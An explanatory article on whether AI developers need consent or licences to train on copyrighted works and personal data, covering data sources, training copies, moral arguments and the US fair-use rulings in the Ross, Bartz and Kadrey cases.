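# Consent and licensing for copyrighted and personal data in AI training

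## What is in an AI training set, and who might have to agree to its use?

Generative AI models, the systems behind chatbots and image generators, get their abilities from a training set, which is a very large collection of text, images, audio or other data. People created most of this material for other purposes. A language model's training set includes novels, news articles, forum posts, scientific papers and computer code, along with a great deal of incidental information about named individuals. Developers gathered most of the data from the internet without asking anyone. Whether they should have asked depends partly on copyright law, which gives authors and publishers control over copying, and partly on privacy law, which gives people some control over information about themselves. Under both, the answer depends on what developers collect and how they use it.

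### Where the material comes from

The European Union requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the types of sources they must report: publicly available datasets, private datasets, material scraped from websites, user data, and synthetic data (text or images that another model produced).

The open web usually supplies the largest share of a training set. Developers can collect pages with a crawler, a program that automatically visits web pages and copies them, but many start from the archive of Common Crawl, a US non-profit that crawls the web regularly and gives the results away. Its October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages. Scraped collections of this sort made up 82 per cent of the data mix OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial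 Intelligence, Part 3* (2025).

Developers tend to describe such material as "publicly available", which means that anyone could download it, whether or not the owner agreed to its use. The Pile, an open dataset used to train several language models, included both Wikipedia, whose contributors license their text for reuse, and Books3, a set of 196,640 books from an unauthorised file-sharing source. Some developers have used shadow libraries, which are websites that distribute pirated copies of books and papers. Books are valuable for training because they are long, edited and full of facts. The Pile included them particularly to teach models to tell a coherent story.

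A developer can also buy books and scan them. Anthropic's *Model Training Notice* lists "physical texts" among the company's sources. The AI Governance Handbook's *Copyright & IP* reports that the judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by authors, treated bought and pirated books differently in June 2025, and that Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion that September. Developers get other material under contract from publishers, picture agencies and data brokers. The Chinese developer DeepSeek (2026) reports in the documentation for its V4 models that it used public internet data and licensed third-party data for the main stage of training.

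Some developers also train on their own customers' posts and chats, which are attractive partly because competitors cannot get them. Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* compared eleven of the European summaries in July 2026. OpenAI and Meta both reported training on user data, while the smaller open projects Apertus, Bielik and SmolLM3 reported none, though nobody audits these answers.

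Developers measure text in tokens, the words and word fragments that software splits it into. An English token averages about three-quarters of a word. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a training set of more than 32 trillion tokens, about the length of 240 million novels. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with an emphasis on Korean that was trained on about 12.5 trillion tokens, with general web documents the largest part. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates that language training sets grow by a factor of 3.7 a year. Growth looks slower among some of the best-known models in its own table, which lists GPT-3 at 370 billion tokens in 2020 and Alibaba's Qwen3 at 36 trillion in 2025. That is about a hundredfold rise, or a factor of about 2.5 a year.

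There is no published figure for the size of the training sets behind the most widely used chatbots. The European form for summarizing training data asks only for a size band, and the top band for text, "more than 10 trillion tokens", includes both Google's Gemini 3 Pro and SmolLM3, a model with only 3 billion parameters. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, an Irish project that grades these summaries, has found 80 of them and lists 46 models that appear to need one but lack it.

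### From web page to model

When a crawler reaches a blog post, it requests the page as a browser would and makes the first copy by saving the result on the developer's storage. A developer who starts with Common Crawl's archive skips the crawling but still makes another copy by downloading the archived one.

Software strips menus, "Read more" links and like counts from raw web text and discards low-quality pages. Filtering can remove most of a dataset. The team behind LAION-5B, an open image dataset, discarded 90 per cent of some 50 billion image-caption pairs. Software also removes duplicates, which reduces memorisation, where a model retains training material closely enough to reproduce it. Cleaning sometimes deletes the author's name and the copyright notice. Meta told a court that it had removed such notices from its training data along with other repetitive text. Anyone at the company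 who later wanted to ask permission to use the text would have to identify its owner again. Each cleaned, filtered or converted version is another copy, and few commenters to the U.S. Copyright Office disputed that these early steps fall under the owner's right to control copying.

Next, software splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with a number. Lawyers have not settled whether this conversion is a separate act of copying. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker leaves the point open in *Copyright, AI, and the Future of Internet Search before the CJEU* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), but thinks it makes little difference because a computer has to copy the text at least temporarily before splitting it.

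To train the model, the developer then copies the dataset to fast storage and feeds it to the model in batches. The model is a fixed structure of calculations plus billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. Given the words "it was the best of times, it was the worst of", the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training software compares this with what Dickens wrote, shifts the weights slightly to make "times" more probable, and goes on to the next token. After trillions of such adjustments, the weights reflect grammar, facts, styles of argument and, for some passages, the exact wording.

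The copies in memory during this stage are short-lived. United States law counts a copy only if it lasts for "more than transitory duration", and one appeals court held that 1.2 seconds in a buffer was too brief. Whether these copies count could therefore depend on the developer's hardware. European law appears stricter because its reproduction right covers temporary and partial copies, and Hacker notes that as few as eleven words can be enough if they are original. This makes little practical difference, because the developer has already made many lasting copies.

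Whether the finished weights count as a copy of the training data is more contentious. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, pointed out to the Copyright Office that the image model Stable Diffusion takes up 4 gigabytes, while the smallest version of its training set takes up around 80,000, so the model cannot contain all those pictures. It can contain some of them, though. Given the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", an image model produced a near-duplicate of a portrait from its training set. The Office considers the weights a copy only of those works whose protected expression the model has retained in substance. That seems right but incomplete, because it leaves open the awkward factual question of whether the model has retained the expression of any particular work.

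After the first round of training, developers usually fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set, such as good answers to sample questions. Fine-tuning produces the same sorts of copies as the first round, and a different company may do it. For example, after Meta released the weights of its Llama 3 models, Perplexity and Nvidia each trained new models from them. A writer who objects may therefore have more than one developer to contact.

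Retrieval is a separate use from training, though people often confuse the two. In retrieval, a system fetches documents when a user asks a question and gives them to the model with the question. For example, if a user asks which show won the drama award at the 2024 Emmys, Anthropic's assistant Claude can send queries to a search engine, pull the full text of articles from CBS or Billboard, and answer from those. Other systems search a database of documents the developer copied in advance. Both methods involve copying, but neither changes the model's weights. A developer can quickly delete an article from a retrieval database, but removing its influence from a trained model is much harder. News publishers worry especially about retrieval because a reader who has the answer may never visit the page it came from.

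### What copyright and privacy law cover

Copyright arises automatically when someone writes down or records an original work. It protects expression, such as the actual sentences or photograph, but not facts, ideas or style. Anyone may reuse the dates in a history book, and a chatbot does not infringe copyright merely by imitating a novelist's style. This is why much of the legal argument concerns the copies that developers make while building a model, as well as what the model later writes.

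In the United States, a copyright owner has the exclusive right to reproduce the work, adapt it, distribute it, and perform or display it in public. Other people can lawfully do these things if they have a licence, which is the owner's permission on stated terms, usually for payment, or if an exception permits the use without the owner's permission. Fair use is one such exception in the United States. It allows some unlicensed copying, and courts weigh four factors to decide whether it applies. The European Union has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works.

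The owner of a work's rights is often not the person who made it. Novelists commonly grant exclusive rights to a publisher, and a newspaper normally owns what its staff reporters write. European Union law also gives press publishers their own right over online use of their publications, except for single words and very short extracts. When Google's Gemini chatbot summarised a Hungarian article about a celebrity's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton, the article's publisher, Like Company, sued.

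Privacy law protects the person the information is about, regardless of who wrote it down. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A name is not necessary, since a description such as "the only dentist in the village" can identify someone. Nor does the information have to be secret, and a fact that someone has already published online is still personal data. A person's date of birth is personal data, even though nobody can own the copyright in it as a bare fact.

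Training sets are full of personal information. DeepSeek says that its main training stage does not need this information and that it screens it out as far as possible, but acknowledges that data on this scale may still contain some. Anthropic has a procedure for requests about personal data it may have collected from public websites. A developer may not need people's consent to use their data, because consent is only one of several legal grounds for using personal data in Europe.

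### One web page, several permissions

A novelist posts a chapter of her memoir on a blogging platform. The chapter names her sister and describes the sister's illness. A photograph that a friend took of the two women appears above the text. A crawler copies the page.

The novelist owns the copyright in the chapter unless she has already sold the memoir, in which case the developer may need to ask her publisher. For the photograph, the developer needs her friend's permission, because copyright in a picture normally belongs to whoever took it, and appearing in it gives the novelist no share. In the US Supreme Court case over Andy Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince, the copyright at stake belonged to Lynn Goldsmith, who had taken the photograph on which Warhol based the portrait.

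The sister has no say under copyright because she didn't write or photograph anything. In Europe, though, the account of her illness is personal data, with extra protection because it concerns health, and the novelist cannot consent to its use on her behalf.

When the novelist opened her account, she also accepted the platform's terms of service. Such terms typically give the company a licence to use whatever its members post, and some allow it to train AI models or let other companies do so. A developer might then get permission from the platform without contacting the novelist. But she could pass on only the rights she had, and she did not have the rights to the friend's photograph.

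The developer's changes to the page affect these people differently. Deleting the sister's name and the picture weakens her claim, though relatives and neighbours may still recognise her. It does not change the novelist's claim. If the developer uses software to reduce the chapter to a list of facts, the list may contain none of the novelist's protected expression, but it still includes the sister's illness.

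Even a developer that could identify all these people would need to know whether to treat their silence as permission. An opt-in rule allows the use of a work or a person's data only after the rights holder or the person agrees, while an opt-out rule allows it unless they object. Anthropic has applied both rules to Claude.ai. It used to train on users' conversations only if they had turned a setting on, but under terms that took effect on 25 September 2025 it may do so unless they have turned the setting off, according to Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. In either case, the account holder controls the setting, even when the conversation includes someone else's writing, such as a pasted letter.

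The EU's copyright exception for text and data mining lets developers mine works commercially if they have lawful access to them, unless the owner has opted out by reserving the right in a machine-readable form. Hacker, in Verfassungsblog, mentions two ways of reversing that default. Lawmakers could require express consent for all commercial AI, or only for general-purpose models and some other uses, keeping the opt-out for socially valuable uses such as medical systems.

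For the memoir page, an opt-out rule helps the novelist if she reads her platform's notices. It does much less for the friend, who may not know the photograph is online. An opt-in rule would instead make the developer responsible for seeking consent, so it would first have to find out that the friend exists.

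## Is it wrong to train on people's work or data without asking?

The law can allow developers to treat people badly and can forbid things that harm nobody. *ARTificial*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal, criticises public debate about generative AI for treating "unethical" and "illegal" as the same thing. The moral arguments are worth examining separately, partly because they support different demands.

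### To be asked, paid or credited

People who object to training often ask for consent, compensation and credit as if these were one demand. Consent would give them the power to refuse, compensation would give them some of the money, and credit would attach their names to what they contributed.

A policy can meet one of the demands for consent, payment and credit without meeting the others. A law that let developers use any book for a fixed fee would get novelists paid without requiring their consent. Under Claude.ai's old opt-in setting, Anthropic asked users before training on their conversations but did not pay them. Wikipedia's contributors have agreed to free reuse on condition of credit, so if a model repeats their sentences without naming them, only the demand for credit is unmet. Where a publisher owns the rights to a book, a developer can ask and pay the publisher without consulting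 the author.

*Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues, 2025) examined the demands for permission, payment and credit separately, in interviews with 20 artists, writers and programmers. Most surveys are less detailed but much larger. The Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS), which collects fees for British writers, surveyed 13,574 of its members in summer 2024. According to Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey*, 91 per cent wanted developers to ask permission, 96 per cent wanted payment and 87 per cent wanted credit. About 81 per cent would welcome a collective licence, under which one organisation grants permission for many writers at once. Many of these writers evidently don't need a developer to ask them about each book.

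In the United States, the Authors Guild's *AG AI Survey Reveals Authors Overwhelmingly Want Consent and Compensation* reports that 96 per cent of respondents wanted both consent and payment, and only 3 per cent accepted training with neither. Because that result combines the two demands, it doesn't show how many authors would accept payment without the right to refuse. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Who Controls Knowledge in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a survey of more than 850 academic book authors. Most did not oppose generative AI, but they strongly favoured consent, attribution and compensation as conditions for using their work.

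These samples probably lean towards people who care about licensing. Self-Publishing Advice points out that ALCS's main business is collecting licence fees, so the authors who answer its surveys are likely to be interested in fees. People also readily say yes when asked if they want to be paid. The surveys are good evidence that authors dislike the present arrangement, but they don't establish what developers owe authors.

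### Control over one's own work

Many artists call training theft. The philosopher Trystan Goetze gives the most careful defence of this charge in *AI Art is Theft* (2024), which starts from John Locke's account of property. On that account, people own themselves and therefore their labour. If they use that labour to make something from materials anyone may use, they own the result. Goetze argues that artists make pictures from shared ideas, stories and techniques, so the pictures belong to them. A developer who builds a product from those pictures without permission therefore takes labour it has no right to. One artist Goetze quotes compares developers to people who send robots to harvest a farmer's wheat and deliver it to bakers.

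Unlike the farmer, who has lost the wheat, the artist still has the picture. Bonner (2026) makes this objection in *Changing the Conversation on Art + AI*, arguing that theft requires taking something away. Goetze agrees that nobody has lost an artwork and that talk of a "heist" is false if taken literally. On Goetze's account, the wrong is using what belongs to someone without her agreement, which treats her as a mere means to the developer's ends. A student who secretly copies a classmate's notes wrongs her in this way, even though the classmate still has the notes.

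A more serious objection is that artists routinely learn from each other's work without asking, so if unpermitted use is theft, every art student is guilty of it. In *Fair Learning*, the legal scholars Lemley and Casey argue that people and machines often copy expression only to learn the ideas in it. A system learning to recognise stop signs needs photographs of them, but not for the photographer's lighting or composition. Nobody owns the idea of a stop sign, so on this view the photographer has nothing to complain about. This seems right for stop signs, but it is less convincing for a model trained to write like a particular novelist, because there the developer wants the expression.

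Critics of the comparison with human learning point to copying and scale. *Comparing AI Training to Human Learning Is Cartoonishly Absurd*, from the Copyright Alliance, a group for rights holders, quotes the U.S. Copyright Office's view that people keep only imperfect impressions of what they read, while training involves perfect copies and almost instant analysis. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* proposes a new right over AI training, which it justifies by the vast amounts of information that these systems can process. But if learning from one book without permission harms nobody, learning from a million is wrong only if some harm builds up with scale. The most likely such harm is competition, which needs a separate argument.

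Goetze appeals instead to what people expected when they shared their work. Artists post pictures knowing that other artists will learn from them, but most didn't know that companies were collecting the pictures to train models. Artistic communities have rules about how others may use shared work. In *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), an interview study of queer artists, one participant compared scraping to "tracing", which means directly copying another fan artist's work without credit or consent. Tracing is taboo among fan artists.

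The argument that people didn't expect their work to be used for training is strongest for older material, because someone who posts a drawing today probably knows that a crawler may collect it. But knowing this doesn't mean they accept it. *Don't train your model on my novel* reports that a sizeable minority of recent books carry a statement forbidding AI training. These statements probably have no legal force, but they make it hard to claim that the writers have silently agreed.

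Other philosophers look for the difference between human learning and AI training in the learner. James McIntyre suggests that a human reader's freedom of thought would outweigh an author's right to control learning, while a model has no such freedom. *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training* (Bozenhard, 2026) argues that we can praise or blame human artists for how they use other people's work, and ask them for their reasons, but cannot do this with a model. This difference is real, but it is unclear why it should mean that training requires permission, since we can still hold the developer and the user responsible. Bozenhard leaves open what property right could be based on this idea.

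### The case for open access

Some opponents of a permission rule argue from the benefits of open knowledge rather than from a comparison with human learning. Any number of people can use a text without using it up. Wide use of knowledge benefits the public, they say, and having to ask every owner would prevent much of that use. They conclude that anyone who can lawfully read something should be free to analyse it and build on it, with or without a machine. Perault (2026) makes roughly this case in *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI*, written for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, and adds that restrictions would hurt start-ups and concentrate the market. The firm has a financial interest in the conclusion, but the older version of the argument comes from legal scholars without one. In the early 2000s, Lawrence Lessig and Jessica Litman were already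 criticising copyright for obstructing creative work online.

The best reply is that a company can train on everyone's writing for free and then charge everyone to use the model. Goetze cites Kai Spiekermann and colleagues, who argue that AI producers' free use of shared information does cause harm, because it creates inequality. The public benefit is a good reason not to let each owner block training, but a much weaker reason to pay owners nothing, since a developer could pay into a common fund without negotiating with anyone.

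### Fair shares and competition

The argument for payment is that models are valuable largely because of the works they learned from, people who help to create value deserve some of it, and most authors have received nothing. Goetze strengthens this argument with John Rawls's principle that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst off. Goetze argues that image generators do the reverse by moving income from artists to large technology companies.

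One difficulty is that each contribution is tiny. A single novel makes up about one part in 240 million of a training set the size of DeepSeek-V4's, so a share based on length would be close to nothing. Authors also draw heavily on earlier authors and seldom pay them. The argument is therefore stronger for creators as a group than for any one of them, and it does not by itself give anyone a right to refuse.

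A writer may have more to complain about than a missing fee if a company uses her books to make a product that replaces her. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) tested whether models can produce such substitutes. The researchers paid 28 writers from leading US creative writing programmes to produce passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. They gave the same instructions and sample passages to three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro). For 30 living authors, they also bought each author's complete works and fine-tuned a separate version of GPT-4o on them.

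The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages for writing quality and faithfulness to the author's style, without knowing which was which. The table shows roughly how often they chose the AI passage. The fine-tuned figures are the researchers' estimates, and the prompted figures are calculated from their published odds ratios.

| AI passages | Writers, quality | Writers, style | General readers, quality | General readers, style |
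|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 27% | 29% | 57% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned on the author | 58% | 74% | 70% | 80% |

Fine-tuning and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author, compared with the $25,000 the writers would charge for a manuscript of that length. The $81 excludes the human work of turning raw text into a publishable novel. A companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), describes interviews with 21 of the writers after they learned that they had preferred AI passages. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing.

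This is strong evidence that a cheap model can imitate a known author well over a page or so, and current models may do better. It is weaker evidence about sales, because the readers did not know which passages came from AI and bought nothing. The human passages were also imitations, so the experiment did not test whether readers would prefer an AI imitation of Rushdie to his own writing. Direct evidence on income is more limited. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* describes a survey of 258 published novelists, in which 39 per cent said generative AI had already reduced their income and 85 per cent expected it to do so in future. These figures rely on the novelists' own judgements about the cause.

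Even if the harm is real, it doesn't follow that developers must ask. A human novelist who learned from library books may also take readers from the authors she read, and she owes them nothing. Chakrabarty and colleagues reply that humans read while AI systems copy, but a writer loses the same sale either way. American courts do, however, weigh market harm when they decide whether copying was fair. A model trained only on willing authors' books would still compete with the unwilling ones. Verso Books' *Labor Not Property* argues that artists should fight over labour, not property, and that looks correct for general-purpose models. Permission would protect a novelist much better against a model fine-tuned on her own books, because that substitute depends on her work in particular.

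### Information outside its setting

None of these arguments covers people who appear in a training set without having written anything. For them, a better starting point is the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. She holds that privacy depends on whether information moves according to the rules of the setting in which people shared it. Those rules cover who passes the information on, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind it is and on what terms it moves. For example, a doctor may tell a surgeon about a patient's tumour but may not tell the patient's employer.

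The argument against training without consent is that people share personal information under the rules of one setting, and moving it into a very different one, as training does, requires their agreement. Goetze compares this to social media companies that invited people to share their lives with friends and then used the information to target advertising.

A defender of training can argue that a person who posts on an open web page has accepted that anyone may read it. That is reasonable for someone who publishes her own medical history, but it doesn't apply to the sister in the novelist's memoir, who published nothing. A better defence is that the rules of a setting can change for good reasons. Nissenbaum's theory allows new flows of information that serve the setting's purposes, and a medical model trained on patients' forum posts might qualify. Where the complaint holds, money is a poor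 remedy, and credit would make things worse by attaching the sister's name to her illness.

### When consent means little

All the arguments for asking assume that consent is meaningful, but the privacy scholar Daniel Solove thinks it usually isn't. *Murky Consent* (Solove, 2024) borrows the philosopher Heidi Hurd's description of consent as "moral magic", which can turn a trespass into a dinner party. Consent has this effect only if people understand what they are agreeing to and are free to refuse.

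Hardly anyone reads the terms. Solove cites research in which only one or two in every thousand online software shoppers opened the licence agreement. In another study, making people click "I agree" raised readership by only 1 per cent. One estimate is that reading every privacy notice an average person meets in a year would take 76 days. Even a careful reader may find that the terms change later, since all 122 leading websites in another study reserved the right to alter theirs. On TeachPrivacy, his company's blog, Solove admits that after 25 years of studying privacy he still doesn't know enough to make thoughtful choices about it.

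People may also have too much to lose by refusing. Most online contracts are take-it-or-leave-it, and leaving may mean losing touch with friends or customers. Solove makes this argument about personal data, but creators have a similar problem. McIntyre proposes that website owners should be able to bar crawlers, much as a gallery can forbid photography, and that artists can bargain with the owners for protection. Bozenhard objects that few artists have the bargaining power. Meta trains on public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007, and in many countries users have no practical way to opt out. An illustrator who finds her clients on Instagram can hardly leave. A novelist whose agent negotiates a licence for a single book can refuse much more easily, so her consent deserves more weight.

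Solove considers attempts to repair privacy consent futile. *Privacy Law's Consent Conundrum* (Elvy, 2024), an invited response, looks for ways to make it more meaningful. Solove would keep consent, because some people do want to trade their data for a discount or a free service, but he would let doubtful consent authorise much less. A company that relied on it would have to ask without trickery, avoid uses that people would not reasonably expect, put their interests ahead of its own and avoid unreasonable risks to them. Under those duties, a platform could not justify training on fifteen years of family photographs merely by pointing to a sentence in its terms of service.

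## Does United States law require permission to train on copyrighted work?

Existing US law requires permission for some AI training on copyrighted work, but not all. The Copyright Act does not mention AI training. Because developers copy works when they build a model, training without a licence is lawful only if an exception covers it. Developers rely mainly on fair use, which federal judges have applied to AI training in three leading cases, with different results. A legal search company lost because it had trained on a competitor's summaries. Anthropic won on training but lost on keeping pirated books. Meta won because the authors who sued it had little evidence of harm.

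### The four factors

Judges developed fair use to stop copyright from stifling the creativity it is meant to encourage, and Congress wrote it into the statute in 1976. It is a defence, so once an owner has shown that someone copied a work, the person who copied it has to justify doing so. Courts weigh four factors:

- The purpose of the use. Courts ask whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it has a new purpose or character. A rap group's parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman" could qualify because it commented on the original song. Licensing Warhol's portrait of Prince to a magazine did not, because Goldsmith's photograph could illustrate an article about Prince too.
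- The nature of the work. Novels and songs get more protection than factual works.
- The amount copied, judged against what the purpose requires. Google could scan whole books for its search engine because a search index needs the full text and users saw only snippets.
- The effect on the market for the work. Courts consider what would happen if everyone did what the defendant did, as well as the harm so far.

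Courts have no formula for weighing the fair use factors, though purpose and market effect usually matter most. If the copying is fair use, the developer doesn't need the author's permission and owes her no money. Otherwise, the developer may have to pay damages and stop copying. Fair use has no intermediate outcome that lets the developer copy without permission but requires payment.

The judges in all three leading cases ruled at summary judgment, a stage where a court decides without a trial because the evidence leaves no important fact in real dispute. The results therefore depend heavily on the evidence each side had gathered.

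### A search engine trained on a rival's summaries

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service. Anyone may copy American judicial opinions, but Westlaw's editors add headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in each opinion. Ross Intelligence, a competitor, made software that took a lawyer's question in plain language and returned relevant passages from about ten million opinions.

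The software needed examples of questions and good answers, so Ross hired LegalEase Solutions to write about 25,000 training memos. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, labelled as great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions. The "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

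Ross's own expert identified 2,830 headnotes that closely resembled the memo questions but differed from the wording of the opinions. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, compared the texts and concluded that no reasonable juror could doubt that 2,243 of them had been copied. In February 2025 he rejected Ross's fair use defence. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, agreed with him. It was the first appeals court to rule on whether AI training is fair use.

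Writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross argued that the headnotes were too close to the opinions to be protected. The court disagreed because the editors had to choose which point to cover, which facts to include and how to word it, as TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial work* (2026) explains. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the court got the "merger" doctrine wrong, under which copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. There may be few accurate ways to summarise a rule of law in a sentence or two.

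The court called Ross's use of Westlaw's headnotes "minimally transformative, at best". Ross had made the intuitive argument that its purpose was different because its customers never saw a headnote, while Westlaw shows them to lawyers. The court accepted that training was arguably a slightly different use, but it looked at what the training was for, which was to build a service that helps people find relevant law. Westlaw uses the headnotes for the same purpose. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) explains in detail why Ross's argument failed.

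Ross also relied on the Google Books case and on cases that let programmers copy software to make their own programs compatible with it, but the court found that these cases differed from Ross's. Google's search tool could lead people to buy the books, whereas Ross wanted lawyers to leave Westlaw. The programmers had needed to copy, but Ross could have written its questions from the ten million free opinions. Using the headnotes was quicker, but the court held that "ease is not a justification for copying".

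The nature of the work slightly favoured Ross, since headnotes are published and largely factual. On the amount taken, Ross said it had used only 0.08 per cent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, which would be about 22,000, ten times the number in the ruling. The court replied that each headnote is a complete work and that Ross had taken more than it needed. The law firm Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use* (2025) reports that Judge Bibas had decided this factor for Ross. Both courts found that market effect favoured Thomson Reuters. Ross had advertised against Westlaw, its executives hoped to replace Westlaw, and some law firms had switched.

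The ruling has limits. Ross's software was not generative and only returned existing text. The court also left open whether a headnote that repeats a judge's exact words would be protected. Even so, Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect parties to test the reasoning in other AI cases almost immediately. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) gives the rights holders' view.

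The legal risk to developers probably depends on the product. A court that followed the Third Circuit would ask what a generative model is for. That would be a problem for a company that trains on recorded songs to sell new songs. It would be less of a problem for the developer of a general-purpose chatbot, since someone who uses a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet is not using it as a substitute for a novel.

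*AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) overstates the Third Circuit's decision by reporting that training is not fair use wherever a market for licensing the data exists or is emerging. When the court summarised its holding, it gave two reasons why the use was not fair: Ross aspired to compete directly with Thomson Reuters, and it used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. The summary does not mention licensing. Mills reports that the court also saw a rapidly developing market for headnotes as training text. Such a finding would count against Ross on market effect, but it would not settle the other fair use factors or every other case.

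### Bought books and pirated books

Three writers, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic over books it had used in developing Claude. The company had downloaded more than seven million files from pirate sources, including at least five million from Library Genesis. It later spent many millions of dollars on print books, often second-hand. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

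Judge William Alsup, of the federal district court in San Francisco, ruled in June 2025 that these were separate uses and each needed its own justification. He held that training was fair use and "exceedingly transformative", because Anthropic used the books to build a system that writes new text. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their work, and Alsup said that such a claim would have made it a different case. He also held that scanning the bought books was fair use, because Anthropic had paid for each one and replaced the paper copy with a digital copy that it did not distribute.

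Alsup found, however, that fair use did not cover the pirated library. Anthropic had meant to keep the files permanently as a general research collection, including books it might never train on. Each pirated file took the place of a copy that Anthropic could have bought, and buying the same book later did not excuse the earlier download, although it might reduce the damages.

Under this reasoning, a developer needs a lawful copy but not the author's permission. A novelist might receive a royalty on one new hardback, or nothing if Anthropic bought the book used. This rule does very little for authors who want a say over training, even though authors won the part of the case that led to a very large settlement.

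### Meta's narrow victory

Two days later, in the same court, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates, had sued over Meta's Llama models. Meta had discussed spending up to $100 million on book licences before it turned to shadow libraries.

Chhabria agreed that training was highly transformative. Unlike Alsup, he didn't treat the downloads as a separate use, because Meta had made them for training. He thought piracy could still matter, for example if Meta's downloads had helped the shadow libraries survive, but the authors had no evidence of this.

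The authors made two main arguments about market harm. The first was that Llama could reproduce their books, but even prompts designed to extract the text had produced no more than 50 words from any of them. (Other researchers have extracted much longer passages of some famous books.) The second was that Meta had deprived them of licence fees, which Chhabria refused to count as market harm. Meta's expert analysis found no effect on the authors' sales, and the authors had no good answer to it.

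Meta won, but Chhabria wrote that the ruling did not make its training lawful in general and meant only that these authors "made the wrong arguments" and had not gathered evidence for better ones. The ruling applied only to the thirteen authors. It left pending a claim that Meta had uploaded pieces of books to others while downloading them through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system whose users normally do both at once.

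The table shows which side each factor favoured.

| Factor | Ross, appeal | Bartz, training | Bartz, pirated library | Kadrey, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Owner | Developer | Owner | Developer |
| Nature of the work | Developer, slightly | Owner | Owner | Owner |
| Amount copied | Owner | Developer | Owner | Developer |
| Market effect | Owner | Developer | Owner | Developer, for lack of evidence |

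### Market dilution

The better argument Chhabria had in mind is market dilution. A model trained on books can produce vast numbers of new ones, which may take readers from human authors even if they copy nothing. He thought a famous novelist with devoted readers might lose little, while an unknown writer of romances or spy stories might never get noticed. With proper evidence, he thought, this argument would often defeat a fair use defense.

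Alsup had rejected much the same complaint, comparing it to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce an explosion of competing books. In his view, copyright exists to encourage new works, not to protect authors from competition. Chhabria thought the comparison was poor because teaching children to write is nothing like building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the time it would otherwise take.

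Courts have traditionally worried about competition from works substantially similar to the original. Defenders of the market dilution theory answer that the statute requires courts to consider the effect of "the use" on the market, and the use here is the developer's copying. This reading fits the statute's words, but it would be a large change, because a court could hold copying unlawful based on harm from later works that are themselves legal.

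Causation is also a problem, because a model trained only on permitted books would compete with human authors too. Unlicensed copying causes only the extra harm that the unlicensed books make possible. That extra harm is probably largest when a developer fine-tunes a model on one living author's work. The experiment in which readers preferred passages from such models is the kind of evidence the *Kadrey* plaintiffs lacked, although it did not measure sales.

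In May 2025, a month before either California ruling, the U.S. Copyright Office accepted the dilution theory in a report, though it called the theory "uncharted territory". The Office advises Congress, and its views do not bind judges. It published the report as a pre-publication version, and the White House dismissed the Office's director, Shira Perlmutter, the next day.

The US Copyright Office declined to call all training fair or unfair. It thought that training a general-purpose model on a large and varied collection would often be transformative, but less so if the developer wanted output that served the same purpose as the originals. It considered non-commercial research likely to be fair. It thought retrieval was less likely to be transformative than training, because the resulting summaries may replace the original articles. In its view, knowingly using pirated copies should count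 against a developer but not decide the case. It also thought that a company goes beyond established fair use if it uses vast numbers of works commercially to make expressive content that competes with those works, especially if it obtained them illegally.

### Do lost licence fees count as harm?

Besides dilution, authors complain that a developer who should have paid for a licence did not. Developers reply that treating the unpaid fee as evidence of unfairness is circular, because an owner is entitled to a fee only if the use requires permission, and it requires permission only if it is not fair. If an unpaid fee made a use unfair, no use would be fair, since even a parodist or book reviewer could have offered to pay.

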